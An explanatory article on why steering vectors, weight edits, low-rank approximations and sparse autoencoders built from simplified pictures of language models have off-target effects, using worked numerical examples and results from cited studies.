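# Why interventions designed on a simplified picture of a model have off-target effects

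## How a simplified picture of a model becomes an intervention

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Researchers who want different behaviour can reword the prompt, train the model further, or intervene inside it. An intervention here is a deliberate change to a model's weights or to its activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer while it processes an input. A researcher might use one to make a model answer in German, to remove information about gender from its activations, or to make it state that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris.

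Nobody has a complete account of how a large model produces its outputs, so researchers compute these interventions from a simplified picture of the model. The picture may be a single direction, a few principal components, a set of clusters, or a view of one weight matrix as a lookup table. Applying the result to the full model usually changes the target behaviour, but often changes other behaviour too. These unwanted changes are called off-target effects, or side effects. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) give the example of steering towards happiness, which makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others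 in three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, meaning that steering behaviour A affected B differently from how steering B affected A.

### The transformer in brief

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model that Braun (2025) steered in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, this vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector for one token and l the number of the layer, then

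hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and adds a weighted mixture of their transformed vectors. The MLP works on each token separately, with two weight matrices:

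m = W₂ σ(W₁x)

W₁ maps the input x to a longer vector, typically four times as long as the residual stream. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, such as setting negative entries to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Real transformers also rescale the vectors before each part, which these formulas omit. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

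As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever one layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 therefore reaches every later layer, and attention can carry its effects to later tokens. Different quantities also have to share the same dimensions of the stream, because each MLP has about four neurons (entries of its long inner vector) for every dimension. By the middle of a 50-layer model, some 100 neurons per dimension have already contributed to the stream.

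### Directions, projections and matrices

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Many interventions assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a vector of length one, and that the feature is stronger the further an activation extends along that direction. Braun reviews the evidence and concludes that this is approximately true for some features, but that the claim that it is true for all features is "almost certainly false".

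Projection picks out the part of a vector that lies along a direction. For an activation h = (2, 1) and a direction u = (0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the projection of h onto u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. But the subtraction changes both entries of h. If a later layer uses the first entry to measure an unrelated feature, it now receives 0.8 instead of 2.

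The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so all its outputs lie along the column vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest, and the sum of the first r is the closest approximation of rank r. When researchers subtract the mean from a table of activations and run SVD on the result, the leading directions are the principal components, along which the activations vary most. K-means clustering instead sorts vectors into k groups and represents each vector by the mean of its group.

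Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across a sample. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs it maps to zero. For example, the matrix that subtracts the projection onto u = (0.6, 0.8) maps u to (0, 0), so u is in its null space.

### The common procedure

Interventions as different as steering and fact editing share four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of inputs and record its activations at a chosen place.
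2. Fit a simple description to those activations.
3. Compute a change from the description.
4. Apply the change to the full model, on every input that it receives from then on.

Wehner and colleagues similarly divide the work into identifying a representation and then using it to control the model. They add that the form of the description assumes a particular geometry. For example, a single vector can capture a concept only to the extent that the model represents that concept along a line. Some methods depart from this scheme by optimising a vector directly against the model's outputs or by adjusting the strength of the change for each input.

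A simplified picture of a model can depend heavily on the inputs used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, used SVD and k-means on 1,000 training sequences to build simplified versions of attention in small transformers. They stress that principal components depend on both the model and the inputs sampled, so another sample could give different components. An intervention based on the simplified picture will also act on inputs that may be very different from the sample, and a good fit to the sample doesn't guarantee a good fit to those inputs.

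### Three interventions

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to the activations during generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one for answering in German. The researchers ran a model on contrasting German and English prompts, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and averaged the differences. The vector v is thus the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it, and the intervention is

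h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Braun built each vector from 250 multiple-choice questions. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun ran the model once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, took the difference between the activations at the answer letter, and averaged such differences over the questions. The model then receives the same vector at every step of generation, whatever the text is about.

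An erasing projection takes a direction away. With v scaled to length one, it is the subtraction from the numerical example:

h' = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Here the size of the change depends on the input, because an activation with no component along v does not change. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that this formula removes all covariance between the activations and the concept, and that no other affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) can do so while changing the activations less. The proof assumes activations with mean zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions. Real activations seldom meet these conditions, and *LEACE* (2023) gives the formula for the general case.

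Gaintseva and colleagues also note that the projection can be built into the weights. If a layer adds Wx to the stream, replacing W with W − v(vᵀW) removes v from everything the layer adds, without extra computation during generation. This is a rank-one change to the weight matrix, because v(vᵀW) is a column vector times a row vector.

Fact editing uses a rank-one change as well, with other vectors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated W₂, the second matrix of one MLP layer, as a linear memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the vector that enters W₂, and the value is the vector that comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method computes a key for "Space Needle" by averaging over short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and sets

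W₂' = W₂ + abᵀ

The vectors a and b make the new matrix return the new value for this key while changing its outputs for keys from a sample of Wikipedia text as little as possible. For any other key k, the output shifts by a(bᵀk). That shift is zero only if k is orthogonal to b, so the edit changes the output for every input whose key overlaps with b, even if the input has nothing to do with the Space Needle.

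### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Efficacy is how well an intervention produces the intended change on the inputs it was designed for. Generalisation is how well the change holds on other inputs where it should hold, such as paraphrases or other languages. Specificity is how little the intervention changes where nothing should change. Papers on fact editing often use "reliability" for efficacy and "locality" for specificity. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines both terms formally, and *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) also uses them.

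*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates the measures with an edit meant to change the model's answer for the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The edit has efficacy if the model prefers Biden in the edited statement. It generalises if the model also names Biden when asked who currently holds the office. It is specific if the model still names Emmanuel Macron as the president of France.

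In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how clearly each response expressed the target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. They tested generalisation by switching from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. To measure side effects, they scored fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities, then subtracted the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive difference means damage. Weak steering sometimes produced a negative difference, which means a side effect can also be an improvement.

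An off-target effect is a difference between the outputs of the changed and the unchanged model on inputs or questions outside the target. Errors that the unchanged model already made therefore don't count. For example, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer before any edit, and it still did so after Meng and colleagues used their rank-one method to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Two rival editing methods did have an off-target effect, because they made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist. With steering, the same response can show both the intended change and an off-target effect. An answer may be in German, as intended, but ignore the question.

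Specificity scores depend heavily on which inputs the test includes. Meng and colleagues tested fine-tuning, a short round of further training on the new fact, in two ways on GPT-2 XL. On unrelated facts from a large pool, accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer to the newly inserted one 78.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 40.4% after. A test on unrelated facts alone would have missed most of the damage. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) calls inputs that closely resemble the target without belonging to it "hard out-of-scope".

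A score that counts changed answers, as Yao and colleagues' does, misses any shift in probability that leaves the top answer the same. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) uses KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions of the original and edited models.

Whether a change counts as off-target depends partly on what the designer meant to change. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, an edit about the British prime minister should also change the answer to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", because the new fact implies a new answer. Someone who meant to change only the answers to the original question and its paraphrases would count this as a side effect.

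### Where the procedure can go wrong

The procedure can fail in four ways. The description may omit something the model uses, because fitting captures the most prominent patterns in the sample, which are not necessarily the ones the model's computation depends on. Other features may share the chosen direction, so changing one changes them all. The changed activation may be unlike any the model produces on its own, so later layers have to process a vector unlike those they received in training. The change may also affect inputs it wasn't meant for, because the same fixed vector or matrix is applied to every input.

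## What low-rank and clustered approximations leave out

An approximation of a model always leaves something out. How much this matters for an intervention depends on whether the omitted part affects the output, and on which inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested this on small transformers by simplifying one attention head (a single attention unit within a layer) at a time and running the transformer with the simplified head in place. They checked whether its predictions still matched the original's, both on inputs like the training data and on new kinds of input.

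### Matching brackets

Their main task was Dyck-(20,10), a language of balanced brackets. In a valid sentence, every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, and pairs never cross, so ([])[] is valid and ([)] isn't. There are 20 types of bracket, and at most 10 brackets can be open at once (the nesting depth). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, however far back it is, and produce the closing bracket of the same type.

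Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 32-entry vectors on 200,000 such sentences. Its first layer appears to compute the nesting depth at each position, and its second layer uses the depth to find the bracket that needs closing. Attention finds this bracket using two vectors per token, a query q and a key k (unrelated to the keys in fact editing). The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ), so it is largest where the query and key align best.

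They simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- Projection: they ran SVD on the keys and queries from their training sample, then projected every key and query onto the first few singular vectors.
- Clustering: they ran k-means on the same keys and queries, and replaced each one with the nearest cluster centre.
- One-hot attention: they gave all the weight to the highest-scoring key and none to the others. Unlike projection and clustering, this uses no data.

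Some test sentences had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sentence but used different bracket types. Others had new patterns but were nested no deeper than the training sentences, and the rest were nested deeper than any training sentence. The original model was almost perfect on the first two groups and about 75% accurate on the third.

With four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original model's predictions on seen patterns. On unseen patterns, the original generalised almost perfectly, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it. Clustering produced the same kind of gap. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

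One-hot attention, by contrast, was slightly more accurate than the original at unseen depths and matched it everywhere else. The improvement was clearest where the original gave the correct bracket the most weight but also gave some to others, because one-hot attention removes that extra weight.

The projection preserved whether a depth was odd or even but represented exact depth less precisely. Matching brackets are always an odd number of positions apart, and whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. When the simplified model made errors on unseen patterns, it usually attended to a position an even number of positions away from the one the original attended to. On deeper sentences, a version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model may encode greater depths partly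 along extra directions, which an SVD of shallower sentences would discard.

### Copying words in code

The same gap appeared in larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified each head separately and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages.

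The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already occurred in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords, which depend more on nearby text. One head stood out because reducing its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the unseen languages. It seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Copying needs a precise match between a query and a key, so it may depend on more dimensions than predicting a space does.

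Some new kinds of input produced no gap. Java functions with deeper nesting produced none, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, using a familiar verb in new combinations produced no gap, and longer sequences produced only a small one.

### Variance and importance

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The sample used to fit the approximation may lack the inputs on which a feature varies, in which case a broader sample would help. An important feature can also account for little of the variance, so the approximation may drop it even if the sample contains every relevant input.

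*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) demonstrated the second possibility. Small networks were trained to compute two independent properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined one output, so both mattered equally. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). The top principal components separated the inputs by the easy property and showed almost no trace of the hard one.

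Part of the reason is that networks learn simple features sooner, and features learned sooner end up with more variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the complex feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but didn't close. A complex feature can also be computed in several different ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. More common features tend to have more variance too. The researchers found similar biases in transformers, although some combinations of task and architecture weakened or reversed them.

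A small example shows how such a feature drops out. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the model answers "yes" if

s = h₁ + 4h₂

is positive and "no" otherwise. On every input, h₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. On 99% of inputs h₂ is 0, and on the remaining 1% it is +1 or −1, again with equal probability and independently of h₁. The variance of h₁ is 1 and that of h₂ is 0.01, so h₂ carries about 1% of the total. On common inputs h₁ decides the answer. On rare ones h₂ does, because 4 outweighs 1.

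An approximation with one component keeps h₁ and sets h₂ to zero. It explains 99% of the variance and matches the model's answer on 99.5% of inputs: all of the common ones and half of the rare ones, which is no better than chance. If half of all inputs were rare ones, overall agreement would fall to 75%. Refitting the approximation to these inputs wouldn't help, because the variance of h₂ would rise only to 0.5, still below h₁'s variance of 1, and the approximation would drop h₂ again.

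Suppose a researcher uses this approximation to try to make the model always answer "yes". Since h₁ alone seems to decide the answer, the researcher adds 2 to it. This works on every common input, because h₁ becomes 1 or 3. But on rare inputs with h₂ = −1, s is −3 or −1 and the answer is still "no". The intervention works on 99.5% of the original sample but fails on half of the rare inputs. If the researcher instead replaced every activation with its approximation, the answer would change on half of the rare inputs, which would be an off-target effect.

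This step from approximation to intervention is an inference. Friedman and colleagues tested approximations of small models but didn't compute steering vectors or weight edits from them, so their results don't show how often such interventions fail or how badly. The inference is plausible because an intervention computed from an approximation can't account for what the approximation omits. It is also relevant to editing methods that treat low-variance directions as a null space, and to steering methods that compute a separate direction for each cluster.

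### Writing the approximation into the model

In one line of work, the approximation is itself the intervention. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, replaced single weight matrices with low-rank versions and left them that way. They call the method layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. It takes the SVD of a weight matrix,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and keeps only the r terms with the largest singular values σ. For an input x, each deleted term would have added σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀx) to the output. A small σᵢ makes this contribution small for an input of ordinary length, but later layers may still be sensitive to the direction uᵢ.

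This decomposition uses only the weights, but Sharma and colleagues used data to choose the matrix, layer and rank. They searched for the combination with the highest accuracy on 20% of each dataset, then tested it on the other 80%. Their most detailed results are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% when they cut the first MLP matrix in the last layer to 1% of its full rank. The largest gains were on facts that rarely appear in the training data. GPT-J also became more consistent across paraphrases of questions it already answered correctly.

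The results on other tasks were more mixed. In the table, loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, facts (CounterFact) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 5.78 → 5.05 |
| GPT-J, gender from a biography | 70.9% → 97.5% | 3.86 → 4.20 |
| GPT-J, profession from a biography | 75.6% → 82.1% | 4.64 → 4.91 |
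| GPT-J, multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 3.40 → 3.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 50.5% → 56.2% | 0.95 → 1.04 |

In three of the five rows, accuracy improved while loss got worse. This can happen when a model is right more often but assigns even less probability to the correct answer on the examples it still gets wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested what LASER removes by keeping only the small components. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model then produced common words such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, report that in Pythia-1B, LASER cut the probability of "the" after "Madrid is located in" from 49.9% to 2.7% and raised that of "Spain" from 7.9% to 30.0%. They argue that MLP layers learn simple associations between neighbouring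 words early in training, while attention learns to use the wider context. In a two-layer transformer they trained on sequences with a frequent "noise" token, removing the second MLP raised the probability of the correct token to about 98%.

But what counts as noise depends on the task. "The" is a bad answer in a quiz but a good next word in most prose. LASER raised GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. Lost word associations may be part of the reason, but Sharma and colleagues say they don't fully understand the increase.

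LASER can help or hurt a model on the same benchmark, depending on how many worked examples are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 46.1% with one example, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.8% with the standard eight. Another model, Phi-3, gained ten percentage points with one example and lost 0.4 with eight.

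Which components a model can do without depends on the task. For GPT-J, the best layer to reduce was the last of 28 for CounterFact, the fifteenth for gender and the eighth for TruthfulQA, where the best setting kept 80% of the rank. Reducing the MLPs in early layers made its answers on CounterFact worse. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested the ranking by size more directly, by deleting singular values a tenth at a time. It found that deleting the largest tenth always did great damage, but that in some MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

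### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a richer approximation. Where a low-rank projection uses the same few directions for every input, an SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and picks a few of them for each activation x:

z = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + W₂z

Here σ is a nonlinearity that leaves most entries of z at zero, W₁ and W₂ are the SAE's own matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and x̂ is the reconstruction. For an activation with 4,096 entries, z might have 16,384 entries, at most 64 of them nonzero. Researchers treat each column of W₂ as a feature that they can interpret, strengthen or remove. The error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

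In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split this error into a part that a linear map could predict from x and a nonlinear remainder. When they replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions, adding back either part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. In middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features shrank the linear part but left the nonlinear part almost constant. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove the error.

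Researchers disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up work found no such difference when it compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. SAE errors are therefore still harmful, but only about as much as other realistic changes of the same size.

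Newer measurements also show that the omitted part affects the output. They often report the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activation, and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with no activation. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found that ordinary SAE reconstructions recovered 97–99%. It also tested a variant that first discards a "quiet" component of the activation. Discarding just this component, without using an SAE, reduced recovery to 92–95%. Adding it back to the variant's reconstructions raised recovery to 99% in every setting.

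A reconstruction can also improve a model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE that recovered 103% of the loss in one setting, meaning the model predicted text better from the reconstruction than from its own activation. As with LASER, the omitted part had been making predictions worse on average. The outputs still changed, and answers on particular inputs could be worse even though the average improved.

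### When a good fit hides a large error

SAE researchers often judge a reconstruction by the share of variance it explains, and this figure can be very misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which the first principal component holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is a small number of extremely large values that direct attention to particular tokens. If w is this component's share of the variance, then

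total error = w × (error on the component) + (1 − w) × (error on everything else)

where each error is the unexplained fraction of the variance in question. An SAE reconstructs the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything else makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE missed 33% of that, which is about 0.04% of the total, and so it appeared to explain 99.96%.

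Some publicly released SAEs have the same problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant component was typically about twice the reported total. For other collections that rescale activations first, the two figures were nearly equal. To remedy the problem, Delisle and Tan tried setting the dominant component aside, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the component back. Inserting the reconstruction into the model then did up to 44% less damage.

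Like the projections in the bracket experiments, SAEs can fail on new inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy case with three features. The training data paired the first feature with the second, and the second with the third. The SAE failed to reconstruct the first together with the third. Sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input, succeeded.

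*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary logistic regression on the activations of real language models. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse to test inputs that differed from the training inputs, for example in language or in the names they used.

Reconstruction error also poorly predicts what happens when a researcher changes several features at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three simple tasks, measuring how well the effects of individual features predicted their joint effect on the model's behaviour. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation with mistakes in these predictions (all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.03).

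Delisle and Tan come closest to testing whether a flawed approximation leads to a failed intervention. Researchers often rank SAE features by how much removing each one damages the model, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. An SAE can build the dominant component from many different sets of features, as long as their contributions in other directions cancel out. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important even if it represents nothing in particular.

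They then used five of the top 50 features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". An attempt counted as a success only if the preference changed when the subject of the sentence changed and stayed the same when another noun did. With the usual ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left out features that overlapped with the dominant component, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where that component holds only 78% of the variance, the success rate was 64–65% with either method.

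## How changing one feature changes others that share its direction

An intervention based on a simplified picture could have side effects even if the picture left nothing out. Moving an activation along one feature's direction also changes every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. The size of each change depends on the overlap and the strength of the intervention.

### Features as directions

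The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent features as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two claims: activations break down into features that make sense independently, and each feature j has a direction wⱼ. If xⱼ is the strength of feature j, the activation is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

Finding xⱼ from a text may require a very nonlinear computation, but only the step from the features to the activation needs to be linear. This format suits neural networks because a neuron computes an inner product with its input, so it can pick out such a feature in one step.

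Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses in which researchers call the representation of a concept "linear". The differences within word pairs such as "king" and "queen" may be parallel, a linear classifier may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector may change the concept without changing others. Linearity in one sense doesn't guarantee it in the others, so the direction that best measures a concept may be a poor one to add.

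### More features than dimensions

A space with n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a small model that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover them:

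x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a constant vector. Column j of W is the direction wⱼ, so the entry in row i, column j of WᵀW is wᵢ·wⱼ, the overlap between features i and j. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls WᵀW the interference matrix.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was present. When features were present on most inputs, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference. Without the ReLU, the model never benefits from storing more features than it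 has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

### The size of the side effect

Suppose a later part of the model measures a feature by the inner product w·h. After an intervention adds αv, the measurement becomes

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(v·w)

The side effect is therefore α(v·w). For a linear measurement at the place of the intervention, this is exact and the same for every input. For an output that depends on h nonlinearly, it is a first-order approximation that holds only for small α. In that case w is the gradient (the direction in which the output rises fastest), which varies with the input.

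Take three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Suppose a model represents three features with unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, where the inner product of any two is −1/2, and we measure each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with its vector. Adding αw₁ to the activation raises the first measurement by α and lowers each of the others by α/2. Adding a different vector can't avoid side effects. Since w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, the three measurements always sum to zero, so raising one by α must lower the other two by α in total.

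Random directions overlap less in large models because these have more dimensions. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* shows that the overlap between random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero and has variance 1/n. Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the typical overlap is 1/√4,096 = 1/64. A feature with a random direction would therefore change by only about 1.6% as much as the target, which fits the finding that steering along random directions barely changes judged behaviour.

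Small overlaps can still matter when the steering is strong or many features are involved. If α is 20 times a feature's normal strength, a typical side effect is 20/64, or nearly a third of that strength. If the model stores 16,384 features, four per dimension, the squared side effects add up to about

16,384 × α²/4,096 = 4α²

Together, the unintended changes are as large as a single change of 2α, twice the intended one. Their effect on the output depends on how many of these features it uses at once. Some overlaps will also be unusually large, since about one random direction in 16,000 overlaps with v by more than 1/16.

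Real features aren't arranged at random. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on correlated features, the models placed features that occur together at right angles when possible, and otherwise in similar directions. They tended to place features that never occur together in opposite directions. This causes little interference on natural inputs, which never contain both features. But an intervention that adds one of these features to an input containing the other can weaken or cancel the one already there.

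### How thresholds filter interference

A model can remove small interference with a threshold. In the toy model, ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative b also removes small positive interference. Suppose the model outputs a feature as

ReLU(w·h − 0.2)

and the overlap v·w is 0.1. If the feature is absent, so that w·h = 0, steering with α = 1 raises the measurement to 0.1. This is below the threshold, and the output stays at zero. With α = 5, the measurement is 0.5 and the output is 0.3, as if the feature were present.

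Training fits the threshold to the interference that ordinary inputs produce. In the toy model, no feature is ever stronger than 1, but a researcher can choose an α large enough to push the interference past the threshold. The threshold can also fail at low strengths if several small interferences add up. And it does not block interference with a feature that is already present. For example, if w·h = 1, steering with α = 1 raises the output from 0.8 to 0.9.

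Elhage and colleagues found that such weaknesses are easy to exploit. They changed the toy model's inputs slightly, by at most 10% of the average input's length, to do as much damage as possible. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitate to say how far superposition explains real models' vulnerability to similar attacks.

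### Crowding, contamination and dependence

A steering vector can change an unrelated feature for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Geometric crowding is the overlap between features that results when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. It is a property of the model, so computing v from better examples doesn't remove it. The keys used in fact editing can crowd together in the same way.

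Contamination comes from the two sets of examples, with and without the concept, whose mean activations give v. Let Δⱼ be the average strength of feature j in the first set minus its average in the second. Because each activation is a sum of features times directions, so is the difference between the means:

v = Δ₁w₁ + Δ₂w₂ + …

Every feature whose average differs between the sets enters the vector. Suppose the German prompts are also more formal than the English ones, with a difference of 1 in "German" and 0.4 in "formal". Adding αv then raises formality by 0.4α, even if the two directions are orthogonal. For any feature k with a direction of length one, the total change is

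α(v·wₖ) = αΔₖ + α × (sum of Δⱼ(wⱼ·wₖ) over all other features j)

The first term is contamination by feature k itself, and the rest comes from overlap with other features.

More examples reduce chance differences. With 250 independent examples in each set, the average of an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 1 would typically still differ between the sets by about √(2/250) ≈ 0.09. But a larger sample doesn't help if German prompts are systematically more formal. Matched pairs, such as translations of the same sentence, help because whatever the two versions share cancels out. Classifiers have a similar weakness. Park and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which French text is disproportionately about men, so a classifier for French could also learn to detect men.

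Real dependence means the model uses one feature to compute another. For example, a model might guess where a user lives from the language of their question, then use that guess to choose a currency. Steering it towards German could make it quote prices in euros, even if the two directions are orthogonal and the examples are perfectly matched.

Dependence is hard to distinguish from crowding by inspecting the weights, because overlapping directions can connect two features even when the connection serves no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central issue for explaining a model in general, not just its behaviour on one example.

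### The causal inner product

Angles between features are less meaningful than they seem. In its last step, a model scores each possible next word y by the inner product of the activation h with a word vector γ(y). Park and colleagues point out that for any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the scores the same. This replacement can change the angles between word vectors, so training on the scores alone doesn't determine those angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

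This replacement leaves the product v·w in the side-effect formula unchanged, because v transforms like an activation and w like a word vector, and the two changes cancel. Avoiding side effects requires a v whose product with every unrelated w is zero. For example, in two dimensions, let w₁ = (1, 0) measure gender and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) measure capitalisation. Adding w₁ itself also raises capitalisation by 0.6. Adding v = (1, −0.75) raises gender by 1 and leaves capitalisation unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

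Park and colleagues generalise this idea. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't make both changes. A causal inner product, wᵀMw', is one that is zero for every separable pair. To find M, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of a separable one. They then choose

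M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The vector to add is v = Mw, where w is the average difference over word pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Its product with the w' of any separable concept is wᵀMw' = 0.

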